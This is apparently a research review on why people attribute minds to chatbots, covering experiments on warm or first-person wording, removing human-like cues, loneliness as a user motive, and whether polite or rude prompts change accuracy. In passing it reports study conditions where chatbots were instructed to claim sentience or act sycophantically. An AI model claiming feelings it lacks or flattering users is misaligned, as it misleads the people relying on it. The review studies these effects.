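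Participants in an experiment may guess its purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. Here they had little basis for guessing, because each was given only one version and had no reason to suspect that another existed. They could have guessed that the study was about human-like chatbots, but not which group they were in. As Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out, asking whether a chatbot is conscious suggests the idea to participants. But both groups were asked, so the question could inflate both averages without easily producing the gap between them.

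### Warmth without claims to a mind

Schimmelpfennig's team ran a second study with a chatbot closer to those people actually use, because they did not allow it to deceive users, for instance by claiming to have a body or emotions. They assigned 2,400 people in six countries to four versions of GPT-4o. Two were warm and sociable. Separately, two had human surface features: informal language, emojis, uneven response times and lengths, and a name such as Alex.

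Warmth alone raised the "humanlike" rating by 0.18 on a five-point scale, surface features alone raised it by 0.20, and the two together raised it by 0.39. The effects added up almost exactly, so neither seems to have amplified the other. The combined version also scored reliably higher on six of the nine other items, but not on consciousness, intelligence or competence. The effect on "humanlike" was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

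The result for consciousness differs from AnthroBench's, and sample size probably doesn't explain the difference. In Ibrahim's experiment, the gap in "conscious" ratings was about 60% as large as the gap in "human-like" ratings. The same proportion here would be a gap of about 0.24. The estimate for the "humanlike" item was precise to within ±0.14, so a gap of that size should have been detectable. The most likely explanation is that a warm, informal style makes a chatbot seem more like a person, while ratings of consciousness rise when the chatbot also claims an inner life. Alternatively, consciousness ratings may have had less room to rise, because 75% of people in the team's first study had already called an ordinary chatbot conscious.

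*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied tone more finely. In the study, 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, talked to a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 about one of four topics: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the chatbot's warmth and competence each varied between minimal, medium and maximal. Each of the 58 encountered all nine combinations twice and rated the chatbot after each pair of exchanges.

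Moving from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale. Competence raised trust by 2.31 points but had no reliable effect on human-likeness. Most of the effect of warmth came from the step between minimal and medium (1.02 points), and the step from medium to maximal was too small to distinguish from chance. Making an already friendly chatbot friendlier may therefore change users' impressions much less than removing its friendliness.

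For the other 57 people, the researchers varied two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what somebody feels, as in "It sounds as if your manager embarrassed you". Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as in "I know how that feels", which implies that the chatbot has feelings too. Affective empathy raised human-likeness by 0.49 points and cognitive empathy by 0.37, but only cognitive empathy raised trust. The effects may be larger in emotional conversations, because many participants were asking about biology or history, where there is little to empathise with.

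The risk that participants will guess the study's purpose is more serious in this experiment than in AnthroBench's. Kadambi and her colleagues didn't disclose their aims, but a participant who meets a curt chatbot, then a gushing one, and rates the human-likeness of each can work out what is being tested. Comparing chatbots also draws attention to differences that a person talking to only one might never notice.

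The table compares the three experiments. The last column gives each difference as a fraction of the range of its scale.

| Study | What changed | What people rated | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | All AnthroBench behaviours, encouraged or forbidden | Human-like | 0.98 | 25% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The same | Conscious | 0.60 | 15% |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Warmth and surface features together | Humanlike | 0.39 | 10% |
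| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | The same | Conscious | Not reliable | – |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal or maximal warmth | Human-likeness | 1.31 | 22% |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal or maximal affective empathy | Human-likeness | 0.49 | 8% |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal or maximal cognitive empathy | Human-likeness | 0.37 | 6% |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal or maximal competence | Human-likeness | Not reliable | – |

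### Changing one cue at a time

Even "warmth" combines several cues, so a designer deciding whether to delete a particular word needs narrower experiments. The word "I" has attracted the most attention. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was already objecting to it in 1993, when he contrasted a program that opens with "This is a multiple choice exercise" with one that opens with "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions".

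In 2024, Michelle Cohn and colleagues studied how the wording of a language model's answers affects what users attribute to it. Cheng and colleagues reproduce one of the comparisons in their work on HumT, an answer about an antibiotic dose that reports what either "the system" or "I" found. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Cohn's experiment as evidence that human-like cues make a system seem more accurate. But accuracy is a judgement about the answer, and a user can trust the dose more because "I" sounds confident while still thinking that the chatbot has no mind.

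The evidence on expressions of feeling is more direct, though it is not experimental. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang and Yun (2025) surveyed 123 people about 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They considered eight features, including empathy, fluency and logical reasoning. The model seemed more conscious to respondents in passages where it expressed its own emotions or reflected on its own thinking, and less conscious in passages that heavily emphasized knowledge.

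This agrees with the contrast between AnthroBench's experiment and the one in six countries, in that statements about the model itself seem to matter most for whether people attribute consciousness to it. However, Kang and Yun used the passages as they found them. A passage in which Claude describes its emotions probably comes from a conversation about whether Claude has any, and that topic could raise ratings whatever the wording. Participants also only read the passages, and a reader may judge "I know how that feels" differently from the person who has just had the bad day.

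Imitating the user is a subtler cue. People who get on well tend to converge in their use of small words such as pronouns and articles, so a chatbot that did the same might seem more human. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested this with 162 American adults, who chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. One version was set to keep a helpful, friendly and moderately formal style. For the other, a program analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and instructed the model to adjust its style, for instance by becoming more casual.

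Participants rated the steady version as more human-like, more personal and more satisfying. They also rated it as more adaptive to them (4.14 out of 5) than the version that was actually adapting (3.74). The effect on human-likeness was small, accounting for about 2.7% of the variation in ratings. The evidence for it is also weak, because Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

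Brandt and Wang suspect that a style that shifts between replies makes a chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept stepping out of character. If so, the result fits poorly with the three-factor theory, which predicts that erratic behaviour should make people look harder for a mind. However, the theory ties this effect to the wish to predict behaviour, and the participants had no stake in what the chatbot would do next. The result may also reflect how little the adaptive version adapted. On average, it matched users' style no more closely than the steady version did, and it only kept the match from declining over the conversation. Copying curt users may also have made the chatbot less friendly than its instructions called for, and friendliness is the one cue that has consistently raised human-likeness across experiments.

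### Taking the cues out

If human-like wording raises attribution, removing it should lower attribution, and several groups have studied how to remove it. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human, then compiled 28 types of change from the rewrites and earlier papers. The predictable changes included deleting "I think", apologies and claims to have done things in the physical world. Less predictably, participants corrected spelling and arithmetic because they regarded mistakes as human, and cut unrequested explanations because "overexplaining" suggested a train of thought.

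The rewrites also show that attempts to remove human-like wording can easily fail. In one reply, the chatbot claimed to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012, and a participant only replaced the teenager with "a young AI", which discloses that the speaker is a machine but still gives it a youth. Some participants removed expressions of doubt because they thought a machine should simply state that Lusaka is the capital of Zambia. Others added expressions of doubt to opinions about pop stars to make the program sound less like a fan.

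The team compiled the inventory but left testing which changes work to later research. Nobody rated the rewritten replies for signs of a mind. Of the eleven earlier papers the team found that proposed such changes to a system's text, only five had tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) presents seven rules that developers can put in a programming assistant's configuration file to remove humanlike wording. The rules forbid the first person, displays of emotion, vague hedging, implied preferences, references to earlier conversation, chatty phrasing, and pleasantries. For example, "Let me read the file" becomes "Reading the file". Miller ran 780 short conversations about software tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, half under the rules and half with no instructions.

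The number of human-like markers fell from 1,233 to 33, and first-person pronouns fell from 735 to 1. Replies were also 49% shorter, but this explains only part of the drop, because the rate fell too, from roughly 6 markers per thousand words to 0.3. Miller counted the patterns that the rules had forbidden, so the results show that the chatbot followed its instructions closely. They don't show whether the change affected what users attribute to the chatbot, because no users took part. Miller also did not check whether the missing half of the text was padding or included warnings and worked examples that a programmer would have wanted.

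Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky changed the model itself with a method they call DumT. It uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. They trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the answer with the lower HumT score. To separate the effect of tone from that of extra training, they trained a second copy on 500 preferred answers chosen without regard to HumT.

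The DumT model scored lower for human-like tone than both the second copy and the original. On RewardBench, a standard set of better and worse answers, it did better than the original overall and about as well as the second copy, though its score on ordinary chat fell. The gains should be discounted somewhat because the benchmark partly rewards the change in tone directly. In one of its sets of mathematics problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can improve its score there by avoiding that word.

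The researchers also showed people answers from the DumT model and the original to 500 prompts on which DumT's answer was clearly less human-like. People preferred DumT's answer for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who preferred DumT called its answers more to the point, while those who preferred the original found it more friendly and engaging. The researchers did not ask whether people attributed less of a mind to DumT, so that remains unknown.

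The best evidence that removing cues lowers attribution therefore comes from experiments designed for another purpose. AnthroBench's plain version and Kadambi's minimal-warmth version both seemed less human than their counterparts. Neither experiment included an unmodified chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much of AnthroBench's gap came from removing cues from the plain version and how much from adding outlandish claims to the other.

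### Liking a text and attributing a mind to its source

Before building DumT, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky computed HumT scores for more than 400,000 examples from five collections in which a person or a machine had chosen the better of two answers to the same prompt. In all five, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average. The gap was widest in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred answers were about 4% less likely than rejected ones to have come from a person, relative to a nonhuman source. Greetings were an exception, with no reliable preference either way.

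The pattern is consistent but slight, and with so many examples even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The responses in a pair also differed in more than tone. When one user asked how to make some code asynchronous, one model replied, "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the other explained how. The second answer has the lower HumT score, and people would prefer it whatever they thought of the tone. One of the five collections, UltraFeedback, consists of ratings by an AI model, so it isn't evidence of what users like.

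Some comments from the DumT comparison concern tone. One participant disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". This person preferred the plainer text and attributed no feelings to either model, and the human-like wording irritated them because it failed to persuade them. Another user might dislike the same apology because it convinced her that the computer was sorry, which she found unsettling. A third might enjoy "I know how that feels" without believing that anyone meant it, as one enjoys a well-written character in a novel.

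People's preference between two texts depends on usefulness, length and taste, while an attribution is a belief about what produced the text. HumT's preference data therefore can't show that human-like wording fails to raise attribution, and AnthroBench's ratings can't show that users want such wording. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured preference and attribution separately. It asked participants in advance whether their ideal assistant would be cold or warm, a tool or a friend, measured their attachment to the AI every week, and asked about its consciousness separately at the end. Perceived consciousness correlated only weakly with the other items, at 0.28 to 0.30.

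The distinction also explains an apparent conflict between HumT's finding and Schimmelpfennig's first study, in which 76.2% of participants said they would like their next chatbot to be more human-like than the one they had just used. Those participants had chatted about topics like food, with no task to complete, and were stating a wish about a future conversation partner, whereas many of the people in HumT's collections wanted an answer to a question. Someone could reasonably want a more human-like chatbot for casual conversation and a less human-like one for answering questions.

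Similarly, users can attribute more human qualities to a chatbot without trusting it more. In Schimmelpfennig's second study, users sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one, but they did not entrust it with more of their points in a game with real stakes.

### Describing AI in human terms

Critics of human-like language often object as much to how journalists and companies write about AI as to what chatbots write about themselves. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such descriptions on 815 American adults. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles, then answered similar questions. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films, and each came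 in two versions. For example, one version included the remark that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

The choice of version made almost no difference. Hou and her colleagues measured thirteen outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore support a finding of no effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for twelve outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

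Another group of readers did change their opinions. After reading articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident in safety testing, so the content of an article evidently mattered more than its verbs.

Most of these outcomes are opinions about AI in general, and someone can fear losing control of a system without believing that it has feelings. One task came close to measuring attribution. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like expressions in their descriptions. AnthroBench's participants similarly wrote descriptions of their chatbots. For articles about language models, the data were about 18 times as likely if the two versions affected participants' wording equally as if they affected it differently.

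By contrast, Chen and colleagues' companion video did raise attribution, although it too only described AI to people. But the video made a substantial claim about what kind of thing a language model is, whereas Hou's team changed only the phrasing of each article. Chen and colleagues also asked about mental capacities directly.

Reading in an article that a model "thinks" differs from having a chatbot reply "I know how that feels" when one tells it about a bad day. A reader can take the journalist's verb as a figure of speech, whereas the chatbot's sentence is addressed to the user, responds to something she has just confided, and comes from the thing whose feelings are in question. Hou's null result therefore doesn't contradict the effects of a chatbot's own wording, and those effects are not evidence that newspapers mislead readers when they write that a model thinks.

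## Studies that separate the user's contribution from the output's

The experiments on wording varied the text and randomly assigned readers to it, while the research on loneliness compared people and mostly did not vary the text. Each approach can show that the factor it studies matters, but not how much of an attribution comes from the user and how much from a sentence like "I know how that feels", or whether the sentence works mainly on people who already wanted company.

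The imbalance predates research on chatbots. Cross, Ramsey and colleagues (2016), in *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues*, reviewed research on how people perceive robots and other artificial agents. Most of the studies varied the agent's looks or movements, and fewer examined what the observer knew about the agent.

### What a fair comparison needs

To separate the user's contribution from the output's, a study must vary both the readers and the texts. Researchers need at least two texts that differ in the cue being studied, and several people reading each. They can either have everyone read all the texts or randomly assign readers to texts so that the groups are comparable.

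Researchers also need to know each participant's motive. They can measure it before anyone reads anything, since a warm text might itself change how much company a person wants. Or they can induce it, for instance by asking half the participants to write about a time when others left them out. Inducing the motive gives better evidence because people who score high on a loneliness scale also differ from others in mood, health and time spent online, and any of these could produce a difference that looks like an effect of loneliness.

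One can then write each rating as a sum:

rating = average + user term + output term + interaction + error

The average covers all users and all texts. The user term is how far a person, or a kind of person, rates above or below that average regardless of the text. The output term is how far a text shifts everyone's ratings. The interaction is the effect specific to a pairing of user and text, as when a sentence affects lonely readers but not others. Error is the remaining variation, including the effects of tiredness and misclicks. Separating the interaction from error takes several ratings of each pairing, because a single unusual rating could come from either.

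### An invented example

Suppose that researchers sort users into lonely and not lonely, show each of them a plain or a warm reply to the story about the manager and the missed train, and ask how far the chatbot has feelings, on a scale from 1 to 7. These averages are invented:

| | Plain reply | Warm reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lonely | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Lonely | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
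| Average | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.95 |

The output effect is the difference between the two column averages, 3.7 − 2.2 = 1.5. The user effect is the difference between the two row averages, 3.3 − 2.6 = 0.7. Loneliness raises the plain reply's rating by 0.4 and the warm reply's by 1.0, so the interaction is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

In the formula, half of each main effect lies above the average and half below. The lonely reader of the warm reply therefore scores 2.95 + 0.35 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 4.2. The last number is a quarter of the interaction because the interaction is spread over four cells.

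The effect of wording here is about twice that of loneliness, but this ratio depends on how warm the warm reply was. A reply that goes only a fifth of the way from plain to warm might put "That sounds like a hard day" in front of the same advice. If the effects shrink in proportion, this reply adds 0.24 to the ratings of people who aren't lonely and 0.36 to the ratings of people who are, bringing them to 2.24 and 2.76. The output effect is then 0.30 and the user effect 0.46, so loneliness has a larger effect than wording, even though the people and the way they react haven't changed. The two effects are equal when the reply goes exactly a third of the way.

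The range of users matters in the same way. Loneliness will seem to have little effect among students who are all moderately lonely, but a large effect in a study that recruits both very isolated and very sociable people. Any claim about which factor matters more therefore applies only to the users and texts sampled, and better statistics won't change that. Researchers can sample the replies chatbots actually give and the people who actually use them, then limit their claims to those replies and users.

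The rating scale can also create a spurious interaction between loneliness and tone. If nearly everyone gives the plain reply the lowest possible score, lonely readers' ratings of it can barely differ from other readers' ratings, and loneliness will appear to matter only when the text is warm. This is a concern because many people in the loneliness replication answered at the bottom of the scale.

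### What the three-factor theory predicts

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory implies that motives make cues more effective. If a wish for company makes people more alert to friendly phrases, the interaction between loneliness and friendly wording should be positive, as in the invented table. If lonely people only had a higher baseline of social attribution and everyone reacted alike to the wording, the interaction would be zero. It could be negative at the extreme, because someone as lonely as the castaway with his volleyball needs no friendly wording.

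Expert knowledge should change the effect of effectance motivation, the need to understand and predict a chatbot, much more than the effect of sociality motivation, the need for company. An engineer may predict a chatbot better from technical knowledge than by treating it as human, but that knowledge won't meet her need for company, so a lonely engineer should still attribute more social qualities to it than one who isn't lonely. Testing this requires crossing expertise with a motive, and preferably with wording too. None of the studies below did that.

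The theory also predicts that the effect of wording should fade faster than the effect of loneliness. The knowledge about people that a sentence brings to mind fades as the reader turns to other things, whereas an unmet wish for company lasts until it is met. Researchers could test this by asking users about the chatbot straight after the conversation and again the next day. The main wording experiments asked straight away, when wording should have its greatest advantage over loneliness.

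Interactions also take many participants to detect. With two kinds of user, two texts and equal groups, the uncertainty around the interaction is twice that around the output effect, because the interaction is a difference between two differences. In the invented example, the interaction is also two and a half times smaller than the output effect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study needs about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting the output effect and nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

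### How much belongs to the reader

The most direct estimate of how much the user and the output each contribute comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). The researchers collected 100 short texts advising a friend who faced a possible break-up, 50 written by people and 50 by OpenAI's GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 participants each rated five random texts. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the texts, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing. Because each person rated several texts and many people rated each text, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation in ratings came from the raters, how much came from the texts, and how much was left over.

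| What people rated | Reader | Text | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| Author detects the friend's emotions | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| Author shares the friend's emotions or situation | 32% | 19% | 49% |
| Author wants to engage with empathy | 29% | 21% | 50% |

Readers account for more of the variance than texts in every row, and the gap is widest for shared emotion, which of the four measures comes closest to crediting the author with feelings. The remaining half includes both error and the interaction between reader and text. These can't be separated because nobody rated the same text twice.

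The texts had a narrow range, however. Festor and colleagues chose those that earlier judges had rated most likely to be human, with average scores of 4.87 out of 5 for the human texts and 4.40 for GPT-4's, so a curt or robotic reply would have been excluded. Their statistical model also handled the difference between human and machine authors separately, so the text column probably leaves it out. Adding flat replies would raise the text's share, possibly above the reader's.

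The reader's share also includes habits unrelated to motive, such as ticking 4 where somebody else would tick 3. The researchers recorded attitudes to AI, interest in technology and empathic ability, but not loneliness or the wish for company, and attitudes to AI made only a modest difference. The reader's share, roughly 30%, is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a motive could add across all of these texts. A motive that affects responses to only certain texts could also account for some of the leftover half.

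Festor and colleagues conclude that linguistic features matter more for perceived empathy than beliefs about who wrote the text. Their data support this. GPT-4's texts averaged 3.34 on shared emotion among people who thought a person had written them and 3.23 among those who thought an AI had, a difference well within chance. People who thought an AI had written the text therefore slightly agreed, on average, that it seemed to share the friend's feelings or situation. But the conclusion covers only the text and its label. The reader also influences the ratings, and the table suggests that who the reader is matters more than which of these texts they read.

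### Countries, ages and a chatbot that answers in kind

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked the same "humanlike" question in both of their studies, so the effect of differences between users can be roughly compared with the effect of design. In the first study, the chatbot had the same instructions for every participant. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it 3.98 out of 5 on average, and those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. This gap of 0.69 is nearly twice the 0.39 that the full human-like design added in the second study.

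Ratings rose with age and then fell. In the published equation, they peak in the late forties, about half a point higher than at age twenty. Ratings did not differ reliably between men and women or between heavy and light users of AI.

These comparisons favor the user side. The researchers grouped the countries after seeing the averages, which makes the gap between the groups as wide as possible. People in different countries also use rating scales differently, whatever they are rating. Nationality cannot be randomly assigned, so the 0.69 is correlational, while the 0.39 comes from an experiment. The researchers recorded participants' age, country, religion and experience with AI, which are not motives, but did not record loneliness or a wish for company.

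The larger difficulty is that the chatbot's output differed between countries. Its instructions were in English, but it answered in each participant's language, and participants steered the conversation. Some of the gap between countries may therefore come from what GPT-4o wrote, which was itself partly shaped by the user.

Memory makes the user's contribution harder to separate from the chatbot's output. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, someone who has used a chatbot with memory for months is responding to a version of it that her own behaviour helped create, so she may face a meaningfully different chatbot at the five-hundredth exchange than at the tenth. The formula assumes that user and text are separate, but in a live conversation they aren't entirely. Researchers can restore the separation by giving everyone a fixed text, as Festor and colleagues did, but then participants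 read about someone else's experience rather than their own.

In the second study, the human-like design produced a statistically significant increase in "humanlike" ratings in only three of the six countries, but the samples were too small for this to show that the design's effect differed by country. Each country had about 100 people per version. If ratings vary as much within a country as they do overall, the estimate for a single country is uncertain by about a third of a point either way. Even if the true effect were 0.39 everywhere, the result in each country would fall short of statistical significance more than a third of the time, so three such results out of six would not be unusual.

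An effect that changes direction between groups of users would be harder to explain away. Brazilians who met the more human-like chatbots were more inclined to see AI as a friend and reported more trust in it. Japanese participants who met the version with a human name and informal style, but no added warmth, were less inclined to see AI as a friend and reported less trust in it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these country results exploratory, and the results concern friendship and trust, not attribution itself.

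### Loneliness and friendly wording in the same study

An experiment with Chinese students comes closest to the invented example. In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, Tian and Qiu (2026) first asked 224 students how much they lacked companionship or felt ignored or isolated. They then randomly assigned each student to see one of two mock classroom assistants. One introduced itself as "your personal learning assistant" and said it was sure the student would do even better than yesterday. The other asked the student to complete the learning task and said the system would then unlock the next stage.

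The friendly wording raised positive emotions by 1.76 points on a five-point scale among students one standard deviation above average in loneliness, and by 0.50 points among those one standard deviation below. Loneliness also strengthened the effect on social presence, the sense of human contact and warmth. A parallel experiment with 270 students changed the face and movements of a cartoon crown instead of the wording, and positive emotions rose by 0.83 points among the lonelier students and 0.31 among the less lonely.

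This is the positive interaction that the theory predicts. The evidence on wording is experimental, because participants saw a randomly assigned version, while the evidence on loneliness is correlational. Tian and Qiu also don't report the effect of loneliness on its own, so we can't compare the user effect with the output effect as in the invented table.

Another problem is that the researchers tested loneliness only against presence and emotions. A student can enjoy being told that the assistant is sure of her without believing that software can be sure of anything. The researchers did ask whether the wording seemed natural, human-like, conscious and elegant, and the friendly version averaged 4.10 against 2.73, but they used these ratings only to check their materials. Lonely students may just have been more pleased by kind words. That would also explain why loneliness mattered here but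 not in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika experiment, where the outcome was how human the chatbot seemed.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The effect on positive emotions grew by 0.93 for each point of loneliness in the wording experiment and by 0.79 in the cartoon experiment. The gaps between lonelier and less lonely students imply that loneliness had a standard deviation of about 0.68 in the first sample and 0.33 in the second. Both samples were Chinese students answering the same five-point questionnaire, and a standard deviation of 0.33 would put most of them within a third of a point of each other, so something in the reporting is probably wrong.

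Unlike Tian and Qiu, Zou and Huang (2026) did not vary the output. In *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, they showed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over the same short videos in the same order. The videos featured AI-generated characters, labelled as such, who addressed viewers as if they were family. Viewers then rated how human, emotionally appealing and similar to themselves the characters seemed, along with their own loneliness, social presence, empathy with the character and willingness to buy.

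Lonelier viewers reported more social presence and more empathy. Zou and Huang treat the ratings of human-likeness and appeal as cues, in line with the theory's cognitive factor. But everyone saw identical videos, so differences in those ratings can only come from the viewers or from error. A viewer who was enjoying herself would have rated the characters higher on everything, and that alone would make the ratings correlate. The study therefore can't measure the output's contribution, as Zou and Huang in effect concede when they note that they did not manipulate the cues.

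They also looked for combinations of conditions common among people with a strong intention to buy. Loneliness was a core condition only where viewers also felt similar to the character. This hints at an interaction, but both factors describe the viewer, and the outcome is intention to buy.

In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, people with a stronger wish for company tended to rate the chatbot higher, but not the word games. A rough test suggests that chance would produce a difference this large between the two correlations about 3% of the time, which is modest evidence that the link depends on a suitable object. A chatbot and a word game differ far more than two phrasings of a reply do, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of wording.

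In the trial, the wish for company on the first day predicted ratings of Replika about as well after three weeks as after one, which fits the prediction that a motive's influence persists. However, people who wanted company that day may be people who usually want it. Testing the prediction that a cue's effect fades would require showing the cue once and questioning participants later.

A person's general tendency to anthropomorphise is another user variable, distinct from motive. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites Folk and colleagues (2025) as finding that this tendency predicts how socially connected people feel after talking to a chatbot. This is again a correlation across people, and it concerns connection, not belief in a mind. It could arise because people who anthropomorphise more react more strongly to warm wording, or equally because they feel closer to any chatbot.

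### Assigning both sides in a simulation

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be anxious about attachment, but they can prompt a language model to play someone who is. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The simulated user was an ordinary person, either with no added characteristic or with one of thirteen. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic (told to put the user's comfort first and go along with her) or prosocial (told to encourage her independence). In some conversations, it also had facts about her from supposed earlier sessions.

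The outcome was the share of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. On average it was about 34%. These user descriptions raised it most, in percentage points:

| Added description of the user | Rise in attribution |
|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 13.4 |
| Extraversion | 12.1 |
| Unmet wish for company | 10.2 |
| Openness | 8.5 |
| Wish to understand and predict | 7.6 |
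| Neuroticism | 5.2 |

Both of the theory's motives, effectance and sociality, are present. Descriptions of similar length with no psychological content made practically no difference (0.4 and 0.6 points), so longer prompts don't explain the rises. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on the user's attributions.

This result appears to favor user motives, but the simulation resembles the invented example with the mildly warm reply, because none of the three assistant styles was cold. The neutral assistant was a current commercial model instructed only to be helpful, and Kwok and colleagues found that such models already show more empathy and validation than human supporters do. By contrast, the user descriptions for attachment anxiety and the unmet wish for company both explicitly describe wanting closeness or someone who listens.

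One result does count against the idea that a chatbot's wording drives social attribution. Sycophantic instructions made the assistant present itself as having a mind far more often, but the simulated users did not treat it as having one correspondingly more often. Real people probably would, judging by AnthroBench, where consciousness ratings were higher when the chatbot was instructed to claim sentience. A language model playing a lonely woman may follow its description of her more than the assistant's latest message.

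The measure is also generous, since it counts a user who asks "What do you think?" as attributing a mind, though many people would type that to a chatbot as a conventional phrase. When Yan and colleagues set aside messages that asked for the assistant's view, the effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion fell by about half but remained significant, while the effect of neuroticism fell by three quarters and was no longer significant. Oddly, describing the user as very experienced with AI raised attribution by 3.6 points, about as much as describing the user as inexperienced did. Perhaps any mention of AI in the description leads the simulated user to talk about the assistant more.

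The study varied both the user's characteristics and the assistant's style, but the regression behind these averages only adds up the separate effects of characteristic, style and memory. It has no interaction term for an anxious user with a sycophantic assistant, which is the combination the theory is about. The effect sizes also depend heavily on which language model simulates the user. Attachment anxiety raised attribution by 2 points with one model and by 24 with another. Yan and colleagues therefore offer their results as hypotheses to test on people.

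## What emotional and polite wording in a prompt changes

In Yan and colleagues' simulation, a written description set how much company each user wanted. Real users show this in what they type. The woman with the bad day might write "Please help me, I've had an awful day" or "trains home after 7". Emotional, polite or rude wording in a request is a prompt cue, and people make three claims about prompt cues. The performance claim is that they change how well the model does a task. The tone claim is that they change how warm or cold the reply is. The attribution claim is that writing them changes, or at least reveals, what the user takes the chatbot to be.

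"It pays to be nice to ChatGPT" could mean that politeness makes the chatbot's answers more accurate, makes its replies friendlier, or makes the user feel closer to it. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. A model might solve algebra problems equally well for rude and polite users but write friendlier replies to the polite ones. A user might also feel closer to a chatbot because of what she typed, even if her wording didn't change the reply.

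### Does the model do the task better?

The claim that emotional wording improves performance is popular in large part because of EmotionPrompt, a method introduced in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote eleven sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to ordinary instructions. They tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 45 tasks and reported relative improvements of 8% on an easier set of tasks and 115% on a harder set called BIG-Bench. In a separate study, 106 people judged GPT-4's open-ended answers and rated them 10.9% higher on average when the prompts included the emotional sentences.

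The 8% and 115% gains depend on how the researchers chose the sentences, as both figures match averages of the gains from each task's best-scoring sentence. In the main test on the easier tasks, the models averaged 51.65 with the original instructions and 51.98 across all eleven sentences. The average reached 55.24 only when the researchers used the best-scoring sentence for each task. Choosing the best of eleven afterwards produces a gain even if the sentences do nothing useful. If each sentence shifted a task's score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the eleven would beat the original instructions by about 3 points on average.

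The 115% is also the average of two gains, 17% and 213%. The larger gain is a rise from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. Li and colleagues call the improvement consistent across models, but in the main test on the easier tasks, three of the six models did worse on average with the added sentences, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

Research on politeness has produced contradictory results. In 2024, Yin and colleagues found that rude prompts often made models less accurate and that extreme politeness didn't reliably help. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), Dobariya and Kumar put a polite, neutral or insulting opening before each of 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was most accurate after insulting openings such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" In July 2026 they published a larger test, *Understanding Tone-Dependent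 Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, with 570 questions and four models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both of their tests.

| Test | Model | Questions | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2025 | GPT-4o | 50 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | GPT-4o | 570 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| The same | GPT-5 nano | 570 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
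| The same | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 570 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| The same | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 570 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 86.0 |

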